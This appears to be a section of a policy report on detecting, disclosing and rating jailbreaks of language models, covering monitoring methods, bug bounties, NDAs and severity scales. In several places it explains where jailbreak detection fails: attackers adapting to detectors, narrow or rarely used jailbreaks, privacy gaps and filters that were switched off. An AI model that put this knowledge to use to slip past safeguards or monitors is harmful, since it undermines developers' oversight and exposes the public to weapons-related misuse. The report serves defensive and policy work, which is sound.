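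These results probably overstate how well the method works. Three quarters of the jailbreaks came from just 76 prompts, so the same text kept recurring with a new question attached. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adjust to it. And the simulation introduces each JailbreakChat prompt only on the day its votes peaked, which leaves out the weeks before a jailbreak becomes popular, when detection would matter most for shortening the exposure window.

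### Judging a prompt by its effect

Self-training fails when someone invents a jailbreak unlike any before it. For this case, Piet and colleagues built another system, called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does rather than what it looks like. An automatic moderation tool first picks out conversations where the model gave a harmful answer. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak from the question that came with it. The system attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model that normally refuses all ten. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system counts the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

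At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the familiar jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, more than the self-trained detector missed. It did much better than that detector on two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were not in the dataset. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 79% of one type and 51% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to show analysts possible new threats. The analysts could then add what they find to the self-trained detector's training data.

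The process works only if the moderation tool flags the first answer as harmful. A tool built to detect violence, abuse and similar content might well pass a calm, technical answer about growing a pathogen. Active monitoring also misses narrow jailbreaks by design, because a prompt that works for only one question fails the test with the other ten questions.

### From single alarms to a pattern

About one request in six in Piet's dataset is a jailbreak. The share in real traffic must be far smaller, so even a low false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a model gets ten million requests a day and 100 of them are jailbreaks. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 real ones. A 1% false positive rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

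A check for unusual-looking text would not help much. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats, using a sample from 2.2 million conversations, and found negligible differences on nearly all measures, which included length, vocabulary and predictability. It counted any conversation with a toxic request as an attempt, though, so much of its sample may be people being crude without any jailbreak. Shen and colleagues found that prompts people had shared as jailbreaks were on average 1.5 times as long as other prompts, but many were close in meaning to harmless role-playing games, and a detector could easily confuse the two.

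Grouping the alarms is more promising, because people who copy a jailbreak from the same place send similar text, while false alarms are mostly unrelated. Shen's method of sorting prompts into families by wording could also work on a developer's flagged conversations, and a person should review a new family that appears in, say, 40 accounts within two days. Developers can also group accounts, for example by payment details or shared habits. If one account in a group is using a jailbreak, investigators can review the others' activity.

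In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic disrupted the activity in each case and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Those models' stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if a jailbreak had evaded both the safeguards and the monitoring.

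The number of alarms may help explain why Anthropic gave offline monitoring less priority. The company has good access to its own traffic, but it wrote in a February 2026 risk report that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it hadn't found it "actionable enough to prioritize". It kept its threat intelligence contracts, and that June it still included offline monitoring in Fable 5's safeguards.

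### Why some jailbreaks stay unnoticed

Monitoring is less likely to catch a jailbreak that few people use. If it leads staff to look closely at one jailbroken conversation in a thousand, they will almost certainly see a method that people use 5,000 times, but they have only about a 1% chance of seeing one used ten times. Anthropic expects that a non-expert building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give monitoring more opportunities, but it acknowledges that it isn't sure of this. Someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and never come back.

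Privacy limits what a developer can search. Anthropic's offline monitoring must follow the company's privacy and data retention rules. If a developer deletes conversations after a month, it can't check whether anyone used a newly reported jailbreak more than a month ago. Under agreements with some business customers, the developer keeps none of their conversations. Fast classifiers can still check this traffic as it passes, but slower classifiers can't check it afterward, and nobody can search it for earlier uses of the jailbreak.

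Blind spots can also arise by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging for the contractor chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic could do this search only because the raw transcripts still existed.

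Attackers who keep a method private are the hardest to catch. In May 2025 Anthropic thought it unlikely that such a method would give anyone sustained help. The attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters, testers and hobbyists who report or publish jailbreaks. A black-market seller would have to limit sales to people who would never reveal it, even for a reward. Different people seem to find the same flaws at a high rate, which supports this argument. But a group of Discord users kept a family of prompts off Reddit for 142 days in 2023, and a single person working on one project could keep a secret more easily.

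A developer may never see a particular jailbreak in its traffic, but it could still find the same one by attacking its own model. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system to do this and had compared it with outside bounty hunters on its biological weapons classifiers. This kind of search doesn't use customers' conversations, so privacy rules and attackers' caution don't limit what it can find.

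## Receiving reports through bug bounties and disclosure programmes

A developer that misses a jailbreak in its own traffic may still hear about it from the person who found it. This ends the noticing stage if the finder has somewhere to send a report and somebody at the company reads it. Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from theirs.

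### Programmes that take jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both writers find jailbreaks themselves. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

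In August 2024 Anthropic opened its first jailbreak bounty, which was invite-only. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* describes it as a partnership with HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for others. A new round in May 2025 offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic let participants attack classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). This is the best time to find a jailbreak, because the public is never exposed if the developer fixes it before launch. The round closed on 18 May, and four days later participants moved to a new invite-only bounty on Claude Opus 4.

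Anthropic's disclosure rules are much looser for cyber jailbreaks. After redeploying Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and that finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They may also tell other affected companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

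Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Days after Fable 5 launched, the US government had cut off access to it over an alleged cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic badly needed to show that it handles such reports well. That is plausible, but Anthropic may also think that a leaked biological weapons jailbreak could do more damage than a leaked cyber jailbreak.

OpenAI has run biology bounties since July 2025. The first, described in OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025), offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. OpenAI repeated the offer for GPT-5 that autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and required the jailbreak to work in one app, Codex Desktop. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI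 (2026) turned these campaigns into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

OpenAI also has a wider Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened to the public in March 2026. It covers problems such as hijacked AI agents and evaded account bans, and pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps" (OpenAI, 2026). Few jailbreaks would qualify, because there is usually no single mistake to correct.

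Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a bug bounty called 0DIN that pays for reports of flaws in many companies' models. It rates jailbreaks from low to high severity and pays up to $5,000 for each.

| Programme | Who may enter | What counts | Top payment | Secrecy | Dates | Promised reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invited bounty | Invited people and approved applicants | Universal jailbreaks for weapons questions | $25,000 | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | To 18 May 2025; successor from 22 May 2025 | "Timely feedback" |
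| Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Finder agrees publication date with Anthropic | From July 2026 | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Approved applicants | Universal jailbreaks that pass a biology challenge | $50,000 | NDA | Ongoing from 9 July 2026 | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Jailbreaks only case by case | $7,500 | None in the announcement | From 25 March 2026 | None in the announcement |
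| 0DIN | Adults outside sanctioned countries | Jailbreaks of widely used models | $5,000 | Until 0DIN publishes | Ongoing | 3 business days on scope, 2 weeks to validate |

OpenAI's top award for ordinary security flaws is $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the biology reward. Developers also compete with contests for skilled people's time. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

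Few results from these programmes are public. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on its 2024 bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. It then held a public challenge for about a week, and one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. The two groups attacked different versions of the classifiers, so the results do not prove that open programmes work better. When OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent, it did not report how many people had entered the earlier rounds or whether anyone had won.

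### The rules at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bounties since at least 2023, when it noted that its AI products already had a dedicated channel for reporting content problems (Google, 2023). It kept the exclusion when it launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025. That bounty pays up to $30,000 for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

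Google wants people to report jailbreaks through the reporting buttons in its products, not through its bug bounty. In SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google says it set up the bounty to bring in security and abuse reports quickly and doesn't think it suits content problems. It also says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

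Google may well be right that making a model robust takes years, but it should still block known jailbreak methods in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools. A thumbs-down button lets the user label an answer as unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report. A separate form for legal complaints comes with a warning that Google may not act. Neither has a place to explain how the jailbreak works, so Google might learn about one bad answer without learning the method that produced it.

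Microsoft takes reports of harmful content through the same portal as security flaws but does not normally pay for them. The finder marks the report as "AI derived harm", and Microsoft decides whether it is in scope without giving it a severity rating. To be in scope, an answer about biological weapons, for instance, has to contain information that isn't readily available to the public. In its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft asks people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. Someone who jailbreaks Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, may not know whether the weakness is in an OpenAI model or in Microsoft's own filters. It is safest to report it to both companies, because telling only the wrong one adds a delay.

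Meta accepts reports about its language models only if they show a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no bounty for model vulnerabilities in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has since become SpaceXAI. Its bounty excludes jailbreaks, and in a contact file for security researchers xAI directs them to its AI safety team's email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He got an automated response and nothing else, he and Gleave wrote the following August.

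Someone at xAI may have read the email, and the company could have fixed the problem without telling him. But he had no way of knowing whether to keep quiet, try again or warn someone else. The case also makes it harder to say when a jailbreak became "known to the developer". A company that counts from the day an employee opens a report can claim a fast response even if the report sat unread for months. It would be fairer to count from the day the report arrives, because the developer is responsible for reading its inbox.

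### How a programme's rules add or remove days

Screening applicants can delay the submission of a report. OpenAI opened applications for its first biology bounty on 17 July 2025, and testing began 12 days later. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the wait was 22 days, from 25 August to 16 September. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) confirms that the public was already using the model by then. The wait for GPT-5.5 was only five days, going by the dates in VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026).

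The wait for admission to a programme matters most when the applicant already has a working jailbreak. Someone who starts looking only after being admitted has nothing to report before then, though they might have found a jailbreak sooner if they had started earlier.

Short campaigns also leave gaps. When OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, it invited people interested in biology jailbreaks to apply to its private campaigns when they came up. Applications for the GPT-5.5 campaign opened 29 days later. The ongoing programme should remove most of this delay, because people can apply at any time and those who applied to the GPT-5.5 round don't need to reapply.

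Even an ongoing programme can exclude models that people still use. OpenAI stopped accepting GPT-5.5 jailbreaks on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. A jailbreak that worked only on GPT-5.5 would no longer earn a reward, even if customers still had access to that model.

On the other hand, an open programme can attract more reports than its staff can read. Anthropic kept its 2025 bounty invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company received nearly 10,000 reports of all kinds in 2024 and paid for nearly 600, or about 6%. Meta confirms receipt of each report but warns that a further reply may take some time.

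AI has increased the number of reports that bounty programmes must review. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, split its bounty into a public and a private programme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google froze its bounty for open-source software, and Garland (2026) reports that technology companies are struggling to pick out the real flaws among poorly researched reports (*Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*).

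Jailbreak reports should be easier to check than software vulnerability reports in one respect, since an employee can paste the prompt into the model and see what happens. But it takes an expert to judge whether a long answer about a pathogen is dangerous or just sounds dangerous. A developer would probably lose fewer days by accepting reports from anyone, and having non-expert staff quickly test the prompts and pass on only those that work, than by screening every submitter in advance.

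0DIN recommends that researchers first send an outline of the finding and the names of the affected models. Within three business days, it tells them whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay. If they then submit the details, 0DIN tries to validate them within two weeks. It contacts the developer only after signing a contract with the researcher. It sends only an overview, and the developer has to opt in to get the full report. The developer may therefore hear about the jailbreak two or three weeks after 0DIN did.

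Payment rules also affect how quickly people report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty promised the full $25,000 only to the first person with a universal jailbreak. This gives finders a good reason to report quickly, but much less reason to report another jailbreak after someone has won. By contrast, 0DIN splits the bounty if two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days.

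Paying for every universal jailbreak might be very expensive for a developer. Either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of them in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. At $50,000 each, a hundred would cost $5 million, and many of them might exploit the same few weaknesses.

### The argument over secrecy

The main reason for secrecy is that anyone can use a published jailbreak until the fix is live. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media before then, but they object to how much more the confidentiality agreements restrict. Anthropic's invited bounty bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Embargoes on software flaws, by contrast, normally end.

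Keeping a jailbreak secret after a complete fix doesn't lengthen the exposure window for that model, but it hides how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore think NDAs that require this secrecy protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

NDAs can delay fixes for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the terms don't clearly allow someone who has reported a jailbreak to one developer to tell another. If the finder waits for permission, or decides not to risk it, the second company stays exposed to a method that the first may already have blocked. Anthropic's own rules seem to conflict on this. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers vulnerabilities in its systems, the company asks people to report a flaw separately to every AI organisation it affects.

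Some skilled people may refuse to take part if they have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, were mostly critical of the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one wrote that the subject interested them but an NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation about its own flaws, especially when they may not get paid. We don't know how many good jailbreakers stay away, because these are only a handful of comments and OpenAI has not published figures on who applies.

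People who stay away from these programmes have few good options. Many publish on X instead. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies, and developers' promises not to take legal action against security researchers may not apply where a programme excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market, but its Cyber Jailbreak programme, which has the fairest terms on publication, pays nothing.

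Barton-Cooper and Gleave want narrower NDAs. Finders would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They could also inform governments and any other developer whose models were affected. Every extra recipient makes a leak slightly more likely, but the exception for other developers seems well worth that risk because they can't block a method they don't know about.

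### Who decides whether a report counts

Developers usually grade reports about their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that people who submit jailbreaks can't see the grading rules, and that one company might have little interest in a finding that another rates as top severity. They also think companies are tempted to rate findings as less severe because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, finds that developers listen but dispute how serious a problem is. Developers set their own timetable for the fix and don't guarantee that they will act.

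Outside testers also have an interest in the rating, because they earn money and recognition when a company rates their finding as serious. If nobody else can see the rating rules, it is impossible to tell which side is exaggerating, and an argument over the rating may take up days that the company could have used to work on a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish rules detailed enough for an expert to apply, and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include the decision in its published statistics. Anthropic has already published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Developers have a reason to withhold some detail for biology, because a very detailed list of what counts as dangerous could show an attacker which steps matter most.

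Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest a legal motive for ignoring reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence in court. No direct evidence shows that this motive explains xAI's silence, and a neglected inbox would explain it equally well. Ignoring a detailed warning would also be a poor way to avoid liability, because the sender still has a copy.

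### Telling every affected developer

Developers can also pass jailbreaks to each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the flaws covered. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six members in the pilot. They may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as improving defences against known attacks or training models to close known gaps.

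Sharing jailbreaks through the forum could partly solve the problem with NDAs. An agreement that bars the finder from disclosing a jailbreak probably doesn't stop OpenAI from passing it to Anthropic. But OpenAI would have to choose to do so, and the finder might never know whether it had.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members shared collections of jailbreaks and that this helped them improve their models' safety. The forum did not report how many jailbreaks members shared or how long after discovery they shared them. A collection can help a company train better classifiers even if it arrives months late, but it does little to shorten the exposure window for any one jailbreak. Members would need to alert each other within hours or days of a report to do that.

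The exchange is also small, with only six member companies. xAI is not one of them, so it may miss warnings from the members as well as reports from outsiders. In February the forum was planning a trial with other frontier developers. It is wary of linking the exchange too closely to regulation, because companies might share less if sharing meant they had to report to the authorities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish figures on how much members use the exchange.

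Outside researchers have a newer option in FLARE-AI, a common reporting system proposed by Longpre and colleagues. It sends submissions into CERT/CC's existing process for coordinating reports of software flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released it as an open-source tool in July 2026. FLARE-AI grew out of a wider debate about how outsiders should report flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and another group of colleagues, called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for getting reports to everyone affected.

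A finder could therefore file one report and leave CERT/CC to contact each company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave said in August that the project was at an early stage and depended on developers choosing to engage with it. If developers don't engage, CERT/CC can hardly pressure them by threatening to publish a dangerous jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose going further, with an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would check who submitters are, take reports all year and grade them on a scale developers had helped design. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers would jointly fund the rewards. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how serious they were and how long each fix took.

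These statistics would make it much easier to compare developers' exposure windows. But the clearing house would hold a large stock of working jailbreaks, making it an obvious target for thieves. It would also need money and cooperation from companies that currently refuse to accept jailbreak reports. If it graded every report before passing it on, as 0DIN does, it could add weeks to the wait. It could avoid most of that delay by forwarding each report to the affected developers on the day it arrived and deciding the grade and reward later.

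## Deciding how urgent a jailbreak is

A developer has to decide which jailbreak to fix first. Suppose a team can build one fix a week and has five open reports, the last of which is by far the most dangerous. If the team works in order of arrival, that jailbreak stays open for five weeks. If it spends a day rating all five first, it can start with the most dangerous one and have the fix ready in eight days.

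Many jailbreaks don't need an urgent fix. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign uses such as debugging. Dual-use work helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic isn't very concerned about many of the low-risk requests it blocks, and blocks them only as part of its safety margin. If a jailbreak unlocks only those requests, a fix can wait weeks without much harm.

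Rating a jailbreak can cause a long delay when people disagree about its severity. On 26 June 2026, CNAS said the severity of a reported Fable 5 jailbreak was still contested, two weeks after the US government cut off access to the model because of the jailbreak. Anthropic said the episode showed that the industry has no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, according to Quartz (2026).

### Anthropic's draft scale

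In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and is meant to let developers and governments discuss their risk in the same terms. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

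A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if the model mixes good answers with bad ones that only an expert could tell apart.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works for. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
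- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, once they know the technique.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

Capability gain reflects how expert a hacker the jailbreak's answers can help, while ease of weaponization depends on how little skill with language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that gives useful answers to a veteran hacker, but that only a very skilled prompter can operate, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

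The rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by the same factor. For example, if each point on any axis makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous, two extra points make it nine times as dangerous, whichever axes they come from. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which fits this reading. The exception for capability gain fits too, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm however many people use it.

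The rater can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It may be much worse when combined with other jailbreaks that are not yet fixed. Or there may be no near-term mitigation, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

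The ban on lowering the level prevents a company from calculating an embarrassing level and then reducing it, but the company can still choose low scores to begin with.

Allowing a higher severity level for jailbreaks with no near-term fix makes severity depend partly on the expected length of the exposure window. This is sensible if the level determines how drastic the response should be, since a developer that can't fix a jailbreak for months may need to restrict access to the model in the meantime. It is less helpful for deciding what engineers should work on first, because a CJS-3 jailbreak raised to CJS-4 because nobody knows how to fix it would move ahead of another CJS-3 that engineers could fix the same day.

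### Why a level can fall

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw. Two take place in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. These get the more severe ratings. The third takes place today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, although the model does essentially the same thing as in the other two cases.

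This presumably doesn't conflict with the ban on lowering levels, which limits the rater's discretion within one assessment. A new assessment made against newer tools can result in a lower level.

Discoverability tends to move the other way. Posting a secret jailbreak on a forum raises its discoverability score from zero to the maximum in a minute. A level is therefore reliable only for the date it was calculated, and a developer should recalculate it whenever the jailbreak leaks or a comparable model comes out.

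A jailbreak's level can fall even when the danger hasn't, because the scale estimates how much that jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Log4Shell is less of a threat now partly because many people have patched it. But if a dozen open-weight models became able to find a flaw that nobody had patched, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to find the same flaw would score very low on capability gain, even though attackers would be better off than before. That score is the right one for scheduling a fix to the model, but it would mislead the people who run the vulnerable software about their risk.

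Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools could also seriously underrate it when several companies' models have the same weakness. Anthropic's comparison includes "comparable publicly deployed resources". If one jailbreak worked on five companies' models, and each company counted the other four models as tools that attackers already had, all five could rate it CJS-0 and leave it unfixed. It would be safer to compare a jailbroken model only with what other models do while their safeguards are working.

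### Two other proposals

CNAS suggested its own four axes a few days before Anthropic's draft came out. They apply to any kind of harm, so they could cover a biological weapons jailbreak as well as a cyber one.

| What the rater looks at | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | Capability gain | Unlocks, from minor or already available help to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
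| Range of requests | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, from one prompt to many across several domains |
| Length of task | No separate axis | Depth, from a single exchange to long tasks that the model carries out as an agent |
| Effort to use it | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion, from one expert team to an openly published prompt |
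| Result | A level from 0 to 4 | A judgment, with no formula |

It is also useful to rate a jailbreak's depth, meaning how long it keeps working. A jailbreak that gets one bad answer and then fails is much less useful to a hacker than one that lasts through days of automated work. Depth can change while staff are still rating a report. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

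CNAS also distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing the actual prompt. A published prompt is more urgent because anyone can paste it in, while someone who reads a description of a technique still has to do some work to use it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026). These criteria closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, which isn't surprising because Anthropic is a member of the forum.

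A level shortens the exposure window only if somebody acts sooner because of it. The text of Anthropic's draft doesn't give a response time for any level. CNAS says higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response. Its options range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access, but it doesn't say how many days any of them should take.

### What software security learned about scores

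The Frontier Model Forum's proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic also used CVSS as a model, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a newsletter article by a security practitioner who has criticised CVSS for years.

Resilient Cyber considers CVSS a valuable common language but a poor way to decide what to fix first. A CVSS base score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The article cites research that found prioritizing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Even so, US government agencies spent years using these scores to set patching deadlines.

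CISA has since replaced them with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which leads to a decision instead of a score. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out four questions, each with two possible answers. Together the answers give a deadline. These are six of the 16 combinations:

| Known exploitation? | Reachable from a public network? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline |
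|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for break-ins |

Agencies' deadlines for fixing a flaw depend more on how soon an attack is likely than on how bad it would be. A flaw that would give an attacker total control of a machine can wait for the next major upgrade if nobody is known to exploit it, outsiders can't reach the machine and the attack is hard to automate. If all three conditions are reversed, agencies have three days to fix a flaw even if it gives only partial control. Across the full table, with the other three factors held fixed, known exploitation shortens the deadline in seven of eight cases, while total rather than partial control shortens it in four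 of eight.

In Anthropic's draft, capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly the jailbreak could become a real problem. The rater then adds all four scores together. One jailbreak might give experts major help (4) with a few tasks (1), but take great skill to use (0) and be kept secret by a trusted reporter (0). Another might give a small gain (1) on a single vulnerability (0), but be fairly easy to use (2) and to find (2). Both add up to 5 and get the same provisional level. But the easy one needs a quick block, even a crude one, while the secret one leaves some time to build a careful fix but would be far worse if it leaked. A developer would do better to keep the two halves of the score separate.

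CISA's questions would need changes to work for jailbreaks. Anyone can reach a public chatbot, and pasting a prompt is usually easy to automate. If the answers about exposure and automation are always yes, the table gives 14 days for a jailbreak with partial impact and no known exploitation, and three days for everything else, which doesn't help much in sorting a long queue.

The question about exploitation is still worth borrowing, because neither Anthropic nor CNAS has an axis for whether anyone has already used the jailbreak to do harm. The developer of a hosted model can search its own traffic for such misuse. If it finds a clear case, it should fix that jailbreak first. Finding none is weaker evidence about urgency, since monitoring misses rare uses and some conversations leave no record. If a jailbreak helps with biological weapons, the first serious misuse may be the disaster that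 the fix was meant to prevent.

Software defenders also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that prioritizing flaws by EPSS can cover the same risk as prioritizing them by CVSS, with an eighth of the repair work. A version for jailbreaks would need a large record of which ones attackers had used. Developers could build one from their misuse investigations, but they would have to agree to share their findings.

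Urgency also depends on where the model runs. The same jailbreak is a very different problem in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's production systems. The developer may not know what a business customer has connected to its model, so the customer would have to adjust the level. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't, because most didn't adjust CVSS scores.

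### Whether two raters would agree

Raters can reasonably disagree about how to apply Anthropic's definitions, most clearly about discoverability. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. If a trusted tester finds an easy jailbreak in an afternoon and tells only the developer, one rater could give it the full score because anyone might find it tomorrow, and another could give it 0 because nobody else is known to have it. People often find the same flaws independently, which is a reason to give the higher score.

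Capability gain also depends on what the rater compares the jailbreak with. A rater who includes every specialist hacking tool will see a smaller gain than one who includes only what an average criminal uses. This choice matters a lot because the levels are exponential. If each level were four times as serious as the one below, two raters who were two levels apart would disagree by a factor of 16.

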